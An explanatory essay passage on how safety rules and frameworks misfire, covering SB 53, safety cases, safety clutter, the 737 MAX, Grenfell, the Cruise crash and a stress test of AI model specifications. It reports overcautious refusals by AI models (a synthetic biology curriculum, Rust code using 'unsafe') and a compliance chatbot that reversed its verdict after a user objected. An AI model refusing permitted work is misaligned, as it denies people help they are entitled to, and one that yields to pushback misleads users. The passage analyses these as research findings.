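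The tools have no overall error rate yet, because Tao and colleagues did not establish a legally correct answer for every case. The answer often depends on detailed facts and exceptions. They did find that one questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. Users with a lawful system had to answer falsely that they used none of the listed practices before they could continue. Given the same prompt, a chatbot tool classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5.

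Users can also influence the result. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent, so a company could leave out an awkward fact or choose a flattering description, then repeat the questionnaire until it liked the outcome. In one recorded conversation, a chatbot changed its classification of a system from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a tool that changes its answer after an objection, without a stable legal reason, may also do so when the user is wrong.

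Tao and colleagues did not track how companies used the reports, so the danger of false assurance is plausible but unmeasured. A rough answer may well help a company that would otherwise have known nothing about the Act. The risk is greater for a company that cancels a legal review because it already has a report. The researchers recommend using the tools for a first orientation and never as evidence of compliance.

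### Penalties for breaking a published promise

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, but doesn't prescribe particular safety measures. The framework must cover topics listed in the law, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

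A rule like this can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for 30 days before release, and another promises to test for "an appropriate period". Both intend to test for 30 days, but both release a model after 20 because a competitor has just launched one. It is easy to prove that the first developer broke its promise, while the second probably didn't break its own. The first company's lawyers will advise it to copy the second's wording next year, and employees who want to hold the company to 30 days will then have no specific promise to cite.

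The fine alone gives developers only a weak reason to do this. If p is the chance that a developer breaks a promise, q the chance that the state proves it and F the fine, the expected cost of making the promise is

p × q × F.

With illustrative values of 20% for p and 50% for q, and the maximum fine, the result is $100,000. The law's framework requirement applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so this is less than 0.02% of their revenue. A fine this small hardly deters a breach either. Publicity from an official finding would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, but that harm also falls mainly on developers that made precise promises.

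Public scrutiny discourages vague commitments. Researchers and journalists can compare published frameworks and see when a developer replaces a number with "appropriate". Customers, investors and prospective employees may prefer a company that makes clear commitments. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, which makes it riskier to promise one thing and do another. A voluntary framework carries none of these legal duties, and a company could abandon it quietly.

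How well this works depends on whether readers notice the vagueness and whether anyone acts on it. Readers have noticed it, including Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in established industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 52%, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness.

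These results can't be an effect of SB 53's penalties, which began to apply only in January 2026. They show that developers wrote vague frameworks without any threat of a fine. To find out whether the law makes frameworks vaguer, researchers could score the same companies' later versions on the same criteria and check whether precise commitments have disappeared. They would also need a comparison with developers the law doesn't cover, since companies have other reasons to revise a framework.

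Some loose wording is also sensible. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that very specific commitments may be inappropriate for poorly understood future systems. A promise to use a certain safeguard could tie a developer to an outdated method. They would let a framework promise an outcome, such as safeguards "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", provided that the developer justifies the claim for each system with a safety case. Without the safety case, the same words would commit the developer to almost nothing.

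### Specific rules or safety cases

Regulators have moved from detailed rules toward safety cases before. Buhl and colleagues recount that safety assurance in industries such as energy and transport once meant following detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. A reviewer of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument is convincing. Besides proving that it followed a standard or its own framework, the developer must explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

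This makes a safety case harder to satisfy with empty paperwork, but it also leaves more choices to the developer. The developer normally proposes the setting, the argument and the evidence as well as the safety target, whose choice Khlaaf and Myers West criticised, and it can choose all of these to suit the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues' own sketch of an AI safety case illustrates the difficulty. It defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The evidence it lists includes tests of dangerous capabilities, consultations with experts and a report from outside testers. These could reveal a danger, but they could not measure a probability that small. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be adequate. But a developer that used such a figure in a real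 safety case could make an expert opinion look like a measurement.

Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, despite the poor evidence for them, but much depends on the reviewer, as the Nimrod's unread reports showed.

Specific rules work better where people understand the hazard and an outsider can easily see a breach. A rule that developers must publish the results of every required safety test, including the ones a model failed, leaves less room for interpretation than a promise of "appropriate transparency". A developer could still get around it by running fewer or easier tests. Safety cases suit dangers that differ from one system to the next, but only where a reviewer has the skill and time to examine the developer's argument and the power to reject it. A regulator without such reviewers might do better with a crude rule that its staff can enforce.

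Rules and safety cases can also work together. A rule can set the minimum evidence, so that a developer can't leave out bad results, while a safety case explains why that evidence is enough for the system in question. Gay and colleagues' results suggest also checking the work with a measure that people weren't aiming at. A reviewer might run their own tests after the developer has finished, and an auditor might watch a crane at work before asking for its certificate. Such checks take more work than reading a form, and people will start preparing for them once they become predictable, so reviewers have to keep changing them.

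## Effort spent on the wrong risks

Safety staff have limited time, and thorough checks take longer than reading a form. A rule can make a product less safe even if it adds no faults and misleads nobody, because following it takes time that would have prevented more harm if spent elsewhere. Economists call the value of the lost alternative an opportunity cost.

### A budget for safety work

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that hazard analysis, the search for circumstances in which a system could cause harm, prevents 2 incidents for every 100 hours a team spends on it. A new documentation task prevents 0.1 incidents per 100 hours, because now and then someone notices a problem while filling in the form. If a rule makes the team move 400 hours from hazard analysis to the documents, the team prevents 8 fewer incidents through analysis and 0.4 more through paperwork. The net cost is

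8 − 0.4 = 7.6 incidents.

The documentation task has some value, and anyone who evaluated it alone would record a small success. They would miss the loss, which is the work that the team no longer does.

How much a company loses depends on where the hours come from. Let h be the hours that the rule demands, in hundreds, and d the share of them that the company takes from hazard analysis. It hires extra people for the rest. The number of incidents then changes by

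h(2d − 0.1),

so the rule does harm whenever d is above 5%. If the company hires people for all 400 hours, it has 0.4 fewer incidents than before. If it hires for only 360 of them, the other 40 come out of hazard analysis and it ends up with 0.4 more. Hiring may also help less than the formula suggests, since the engineers who know a system best are often the only people who can write its documents.

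The argument fails if the displaced work would have prevented few incidents. Teams tend to find the obvious hazards first, so the last 400 hours of a long analysis may prevent far fewer incidents than the average of 2 per 100 hours. If those hours would have prevented only 0.1 per 100, moving them to documentation would not reduce safety. Documents can also be useful later, for instance when a record of an old design decision keeps the next team from repeating a mistake.

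### Safety clutter

Rae, Provan and other safety researchers coined "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. In 2018 they identified three sources of it, according to *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026).

One source is duplication, in which two activities do the same job. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) relays an account of a typical case in Australian construction. Written instructions for risky work had grown to between 60 and 90 pages, and nobody read them, so companies added a short risk card covering the same hazards but kept the long instructions. Another source is generalisation, in which a rule is applied where the danger is absent, as when office staff must follow a procedure meant for high-risk field work. The third is over-specification, in which a simple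 precaution becomes a long procedure. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Provan recalls a 28-page instruction for spraying weeds on a path with a biodegradable product that any supermarket sells.

Organisations add such tasks far more easily than they remove them. Accidents and audits regularly prompt new tasks, but few occasions prompt anyone to review the old ones. A manager can add a form with only a plausible account of how it might help, but removing it may mean convincing colleagues that it never will, which is nearly impossible when serious accidents are rare. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk for Queensland's workplace safety regulator, Provan (2020) says that people who question a form risk looking as if they don't care about safety, and that their colleagues fear prosecution if an accident follows its removal.

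Small daily tasks can add up to hours. If a hypothetical building site added four daily ten-minute tasks each year and removed one, its workers would be spending an extra two and a half hours a day on them after five years. One worker told Raheemy and colleagues that the crew held three meetings before a job, beginning at 6:25, and started the job at 9:25. Another spent more than an hour and a half each morning on four safety forms.

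Provan describes a mining site whose managers were proud of their risk cards, which workers filled in before each job. He and the staff went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes as usual. If each card took two minutes, workers spent about 267 hours that month filling them in. Some workers may have talked through a danger and dealt with it without writing it down, so the count could understate what the cards achieved. But the managers could not have known, because they checked only whether people filled in the cards.

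For their 2026 study, Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and a researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter usually depends on how people carry out an activity. For example, a meeting about the day's hazards may be useful where the work happens but nearly useless in a trailer long before the work begins. They call this "conditional clutter", and a company can often fix it by redesigning the task. "Pure clutter" has no value however well people do it, because it rests on a false assumption or has outlived its purpose.

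Raheemy and colleagues give the example of a false assumption that a company's total rate of recordable injuries indicates its risk of deaths. Most recordable injuries are minor, and earlier research they cite found that minor and fatal construction accidents tend to have different immediate causes. Deaths and serious injuries came mainly from missing or ignored work plans and from missing or inadequate controls on dangerous energy. A safety team could therefore lower its injury rate by preventing cut fingers without reducing the risk of falls from a roof.

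These studies rest largely on interviews and observation, and none measures accidents. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies, and they note that nobody has tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter. Workers know how long a form takes, but they are less reliable on what it prevents, since a harness check that a worker finds tedious may one day save that worker's life. Provan's claim that clutter makes organisations less safe is plausible, but he supports it with experience and examples, not accident figures.

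There is a little evidence about what happens when organisations remove safety work. The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that cutting paperwork at an Australian water utility improved productivity, the quality of the work and the way teams talked about safety. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the reported gains do not include fewer injuries. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Decluttering Safety* project plans field experiments to measure the effects of removing safety work. For now, there is good evidence that some safety work wastes time, but only weak evidence of how much harm that causes.

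### Hazard analysis in aircraft and in AI

Engineers who build critical software must also divide their effort. Some of it goes into working out what would make the system dangerous, and some into checking that the finished software does what they intended. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional process in eight steps, which for an autopilot would look like this:

1. Describe the environment, including the aeroplane, the weather, the crew and the ways in which sensors fail.
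2. State what the system must do, such as hold the aeroplane's altitude within a certain range.
3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write safety requirements that restrict what the system may do and how often it may fail.
5. Check that those requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the safety requirements.
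8. Put together the overall argument, with evidence, that all this makes the system safe enough.

Engineers repeat steps when they find a new hazard, which may happen as late as step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby blame aircraft failures on incomplete requirements, which belong to step 5, though the mistake may start in an earlier step or in the wider organisation. They say the checking done in step 7 is not at fault. They cite no accident study for this view, so it rests only on their judgement as experienced specialists.

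Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had defended MCAS by pointing to its record in a military tanker. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. In their account, the failure was that nobody had dealt with the likelihood and the dangers of a fault in a single sensor. MCAS responded to the readings as its designers had specified, so more checking of the code against the specification would not have exposed the problem.

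HAZOP, an established method of hazard analysis, might have identified risks that AI safety guidance missed. Engineers using it go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests adding phrases such as "is a lie" or "is biased" for AI.

The accident record shows where aviation's remaining failures come from, but not what would happen if engineers checked the code less. Mistakes in verification may cause no accidents because companies spend so much on it, so the record doesn't justify moving effort from verification to hazard analysis. But a software rule that covered only verification would leave out the steps where, on this account, aviation still goes wrong.

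Bloomfield and Rushby think AI companies and governments have made a similar omission. In the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024, they found no mention of the traditional practice of identifying hazards, writing explicit requirements to deal with them and designing the whole system to compensate for weak parts. The frameworks relied instead on weak evidence such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model when tests went badly, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. Even "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal they consider more rigorous, covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, validating requirements and the overall argument, which they regard as the hardest and most likely to fail.

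Bloomfield and Rushby object to the choice of dangers in the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The commitments concentrate on catastrophes, especially ones that malicious users might cause. Bloomfield and Rushby want the same attention for ordinary harms from mediocre AI, such as work done badly and a general loss of trust in institutions, because a small harm may become intolerable when millions of people suffer it.

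AI developers can fairly reply that they don't know whether a customer will use a general-purpose model to write advertisements or to summarise medical records, whereas a company that makes an autopilot knows which aeroplane it will control. Without knowing the setting, AI developers can't complete step 1, which the next four steps depend on. Bloomfield and Rushby accept most of this. They would leave the detailed analysis to the companies that build products on the model, and have model developers work through a range of representative uses as well as the worst cases.

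Such analysis is feasible for particular products. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a group led by Jatho applied a modern method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to an AI system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. The group found previously unrecognised hazards in both, arising from how the systems fitted into the organisations around them. Two systems with known uses can't establish that the method would work for a model with thousands of uses, but they suggest that product makers shouldn't leave the analysis to the model's developer.

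Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about the developers themselves. They point out that what AI researchers call a "threat model" closely resembles what an international safety standard calls a hazardous event, so developers already do part of step 3 under another name. But they complain that developers do it inconsistently. A team that looks only for catastrophes has no reason to spend time on the smaller harms that the same fault could cause. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log, which is an ordinary tool in other industries. It is a running list of hazards that an organisation must deal with, and developers could fill much of it from tests and reports they already publish.

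Bloomfield and Rushby's description is now partly out of date. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The document has separate sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four dangers that every signatory to the Code must consider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, provides for regular Risk Reports and for outside experts to review them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version by the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

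The criticism still holds for dangers that nobody has listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which updates their scoring of 12 companies, gives a median score of 16% for identifying risks. No company scored above 10% for having a way to discover new kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 watched two to four areas of danger, and most did not explain why they had left out others. Some did better on working out how a known danger could lead to harm. Meta scored highest, at 41%, partly because its framework describes scenarios and traces the steps by which each catastrophe might happen.

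These scores describe what companies promise in one kind of document, and a company may do more in private. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 revisions and OpenAI's new framework. But they fit the idea of an effort budget well. A company that must report on four listed dangers will assign its specialists to those four and will get little credit for time spent looking for a fifth. The Code also requires signatories to look for other risks, so a regulator could correct this by asking what the search found and how many hours the company spent on it.

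### Training compute as a guide to danger

Regulators have limited staff as well, and must decide which models deserve close attention. They have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

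Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this proxy. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a new ability can be dangerous before anyone has thought of a test for it. Developers can estimate compute from their plans before training starts, but can measure abilities only once a model exists. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs of that size.

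For a common type of language model, a rough estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and falls under the stricter rules. Nobody would expect the second model to be much more dangerous than the first.

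A sharp compute threshold is tolerable if most dangerous models are well above it, but better training methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ in two years and half of that in three, which would put it below the EU threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model work longer on each question, which improves its results without adding to its training compute. A specialised model for designing proteins might need comparatively little compute and still help someone make a weapon.

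Compute also doesn't measure how a model is used. A small model that gives medical advice to 50 million people may do more harm than a huge one that a few laboratories use for physics. This is Bloomfield and Rushby's point about settings again, and no compute threshold can account for it. As training budgets grow, more models also cross a fixed threshold, including some no longer near the frontier, so an office with a fixed number of specialists has less time for each.

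Both laws allow for some of this. The European Commission can place a model below the threshold under the stricter rules because of its abilities or its number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need updating. A 2023 federal order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

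There is no evidence that a compute threshold has made any model more dangerous. That would require a developer or regulator to take effort away from a risky model because it fell below the threshold, and a regulator without a threshold might have examined even fewer models. A threshold works tolerably well for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor reason to ignore the rest. To learn what the threshold misses, a regulator could test a few models just below it each year for the dangers it worries about most.

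## Rules that fail or conflict in unforeseen conditions

A compute threshold becomes less useful gradually as training methods improve, but other rules work well for years and then fail within minutes. People who write rules often leave out the most basic conditions they are assuming, because it doesn't occur to them that these could change. When one does change, someone who follows the rule faithfully may do exactly the wrong thing. Two sound rules can also become dangerous if an event makes it impossible to follow both.

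### "Stay put" at Grenfell Tower

Fire services in Britain have long advised people in blocks of flats to "stay put" when a fire starts in another flat. The advice assumes that the walls, floors and doors will keep the fire inside the flat where it began, which is known as compartmentation. If they do, residents are usually safer at home than on a smoky staircase, and firefighters can use the stairs freely.

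On 14 June 2017 a fire broke out in the kitchen of a flat in Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block in west London. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) describes it as an ordinary kitchen fire in origin and size. But builders had recently covered the concrete tower in cladding made of combustible insulation boards and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. Firefighters put out the fire in the kitchen within minutes of arriving, but it had already spread to the cladding, where they could not fight it successfully. Within 20 minutes a column of flame had reached the top of the building, and within a few hours the fire had engulfed almost all of it. The fire killed 71 people. Another 227 escaped, one of whom died seven months later.

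During the Grenfell Tower fire, the London Fire Brigade kept telling residents to stay in their flats after the assumption behind the advice had failed. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found that the spread of the fire through the cladding should have made the failure clear. Legal Action Group's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published* quotes his conclusion that "the best part of an hour was lost" before the commander revoked the advice. He also called the brigade's planning and preparation for such fires "gravely inadequate". According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry report*, he found that staying put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade, that senior officers considered departing from it unthinkable, and that evacuating the tower could have saved many more lives.

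This is strong evidence that the advice backfired in this fire, since some residents who obeyed it could have left in time. It doesn't show that the advice makes blocks of flats more dangerous in general. Let r be the share of fires that escape from the first flat, g the number of lives that staying put saves in an average fire that doesn't escape, and L the number it costs in one that does. As a general policy, staying put saves lives on balance if

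(1 − r)g > rL.

Suppose, for illustration, that staying put saves one life per 100 contained fires (g = 0.01) and causes 50 deaths each time a fire escapes. The policy then saves more lives than it loses as long as fewer than about one fire in 5,000 escapes.

Once flames are climbing the outside of a building, people are safer leaving for as long as they can still get down the stairs, even if staying is safer in the average fire. The brigade therefore needed a second instruction that set out which signs should make commanders abandon the advice to stay and how to get everyone out. It also needed commanders who were willing to use it early, because evacuation becomes more dangerous as the stairs fill with smoke.

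Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the fire safety requirements of the Building Regulations in England, rested on the same assumption. In its final report, published in September 2024, the inquiry warned that new materials and the practice of adding cladding to existing buildings had made it questionable to assume that compartmentation would be effective. It recommended that the government review the document and include a warning in every section that following the guidance does not guarantee compliance with the law. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) records that ministers fully accepted the recommendation for a review, but lists it as still in progress almost nine years after the fire.

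Inside Housing reports that the brigade was also reluctant to believe that a building could fail to meet the regulations. Its advice to residents therefore depended on the work of designers, builders and inspectors it did not control. Developers of AI products are in a similar position when they write user instructions that assume another company's model will refuse dangerous requests. If the model changes, the instructions can become unsafe even though no one has edited them.

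### Pulling over and standing still after a crash

After a minor collision, a driverless car should move out of the way so that it doesn't block other drivers or an ambulance, but if it may have hit a person, it should stop and stay where it is. Both rules are sensible, and the robotaxi company Cruise had built both into its cars. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between them based on who was involved in the collision, how severe it seemed and which part of the car was hit.

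On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. After about a twentieth of a second, it started moving again to pull out of traffic, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

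The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent traced the dragging to a mistake about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate objects could detect little of the woman except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The software would have ordered an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not accept the position as a proper stopping place.

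Exponent found no broken sensors and no ordinary software faults. The car pulled over because that was the correct response to the collision the software had recorded. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the self-driving car expert Philip Koopman points out that maps will always contain errors and that the sensors had a poor view of the area close to and under the car. The software had braked because it treated the unidentified object ahead as a possible person. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit such an object should not move again without human help.

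Even Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. The car stopped only when her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

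The published reports don't explain why Cruise allowed a car to pull over immediately after a collision, except that it aimed to reach a "minimal risk condition". This is an industry term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk in that state need not be minimal, and that the document defining the term isn't presented as dealing with safety. The name could easily suggest that an engineer has compared the alternatives.

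Koopman (2024) notes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. He suggests that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, but he has no document to prove it. If he is right, the city's reasonable demand for clear roads helped produce a rule that made this crash worse.

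The car asked remote staff for guidance but didn't wait for a reply. They connected within five seconds, when it was already moving. Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified after any detected collision, despite public pressure to keep traffic moving. Waiting can also be dangerous, as the Waymo blackout showed, but a blocked lane rarely does as much harm as driving over someone. He proposes that a car stay still until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath, and remain still if it can't tell. This gives the two rules an order of priority, because the car clears the road only after it has met that condition.

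Such a conflict is hard to discover by driving. Cruise estimated that its software would cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so if such collisions occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one by then was between about 5% and 39%. Some Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened. Koopman replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable, so engineers could have considered the case in a methodical hazard analysis before any car was on the road.

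Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said that an updated car would have remained stationary in the same crash. This is an unusually direct comparison of the outcome with and without the pull-over, but it covers only one collision. Cruise has not shown how many other collisions the pull-over rule prevented by moving stopped cars out of traffic.

### Contradictions in model specifications

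A model specification contains many more rules than Cruise's collision software, and users can put a model in situations that no engineer would think to simulate. Developers train models partly on these documents. If two principles conflict, training may reward opposite answers at different times.

Researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere looked for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each pair, AI models wrote a request that would force a choice between the two values, then two more versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one value or the other. In one request,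 the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, with no caveats. A model has to choose between doing the task as asked and protecting the business from a bad decision.

After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, and they put them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. To measure disagreement, they had a Claude model describe seven possible ways of answering each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The same model then matched each real answer to the closest description. For each request there were thus two sets of 12 scores, one for each value, and the disagreement D was the larger of their standard deviations:

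D = max(SD₁, SD₂).

The researchers counted a D of 1.5 or more as high. For example, D would be exactly 1.5 if six models scored 6 and six scored 3 on the same value. In a varied set of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies might disagree because the companies want different things, so a test of five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec, was more revealing. Three AI judges read the whole spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. The table counts an answer as flagged if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

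| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models answer very differently and judges flag every answer, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. Zhang and colleagues found apparent examples of this. The Model Spec included the principle "assume best intentions" and also restricted dangerous help. When a user asked for information with both a legitimate research use and a harmful one, answering broke the safety principle, while refusing broke the principle of assuming best intentions. The Model Spec did not list the particular danger, so it gave no way to decide between the two principles.

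In other cases, models interpreted a single principle differently. When asked whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges faulted both for departing from "an objective point of view", although it is hard to say what an objective answer would be. The judges also disagreed about interpretation. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, a model supplied one that contained no false statements. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Each pair of judges agreed in only about 70% of cases.

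The figures also show that outright contradictions are less common than disagreement. Even among requests that divided the OpenAI models, at least one of the five answers passed about 95% of the time, so following the document was usually possible. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday conversations. When all five models fail, the cause could be a shared weakness rather than a flaw in the document. The only judges were other AI models, which interpreted the document differently from one another.

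The study also did not measure harm or compare these models with ones trained without a specification. It therefore shows that the April 2025 version of the Model Spec gave inconsistent guidance in hard cases, but not that the document made the models more dangerous. Developers can still use such results to find flaws in a specification before users do. When models trained on the same text respond differently to a request, the text contains a sentence worth rewriting.

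### Judgement and firm limits

OpenAI made a larger change in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a model should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what the person wants. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept human oversight and the boundaries that the model must not cross. The company's reason is that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

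The 3,307 values in the stress test can form about 5.5 million pairs, and nobody could write a rule for each, let alone for conflicts among three or four values. A model that understands a rule's purpose has some chance of handling a case the rule's writers never imagined. Adding rules can also make matters worse, since each new rule may conflict with the others. Training in judgement can carry over to new situations, as it did in Anthropic's research on ethical dilemmas.

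One argument for firm limits is that the people who rely on a model can check whether it keeps to them. A hospital or a regulator can check whether a model ever reveals patients' names, because everyone can recognise a breach. It is much harder to check whether a model shows enough care, and the three judges in the stress test could not agree even on a fairly detailed text. A reader can also predict less from a guidance document when more of the outcome depends on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the reorganisation, says that more capable AI needs "a clear public framework" for its behaviour.

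Judgement can also make a model easier to persuade. Someone who wants help with a weapon can invent a sympathetic reason for asking, and a model that weighs reasons may accept it. A firm limit makes the reason irrelevant, provided that training has made the model keep to the limit.

Replacing rules with values changes how conflicts are settled but doesn't remove them. Zhang and colleagues built each of their requests from two values, and people would consider most of these values good. Where the text gives no order of priority, the model's training determines which value comes first, and different companies' training leads to different results. In the requests that divided the models most, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. A user can't tell from a list of five values which one a model will put first.

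Firm limits go wrong in the opposite way, by blocking harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues ran their test, Anthropic had fitted Claude 4 Opus with an extra filter for biological dangers, and the model refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology. Some larger, more capable models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust because it used a feature called "unsafe", while smaller versions correctly treated the request as harmless.

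Whether such refusals matter depends on what the user does next. A student can find a reading list elsewhere, but a person who asks about a possible overdose may have little time to look for another source. This suggests reserving firm limits for cases in which a wrong answer could be catastrophic and a refusal would do little harm. Rules that require an action can conflict with prohibitions, as "clear the road" did in San Francisco. If the limits only forbid actions, a model can obey all of them at once by declining, but the writers still have to make sure that doing nothing is safe where people will use the model.

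OpenAI's new document sets firm boundaries and allows judgement within them, so the practical dispute is over where to draw the boundaries. Developers also need to ensure that training doesn't reward what the text forbids, as it did in the reward hacking experiments. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues that the stress test cites, offers another way to make judgement more predictable. It borrows from courts' methods of interpreting statutes to propose rules for reading conflicting principles. Such rules would leave room for new cases, and outsiders would know how a model should reason about them.

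### A promise to pause alone

Conditions can also change after an AI company writes a rule for itself. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, a research centre that analysed the policy's later revision, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

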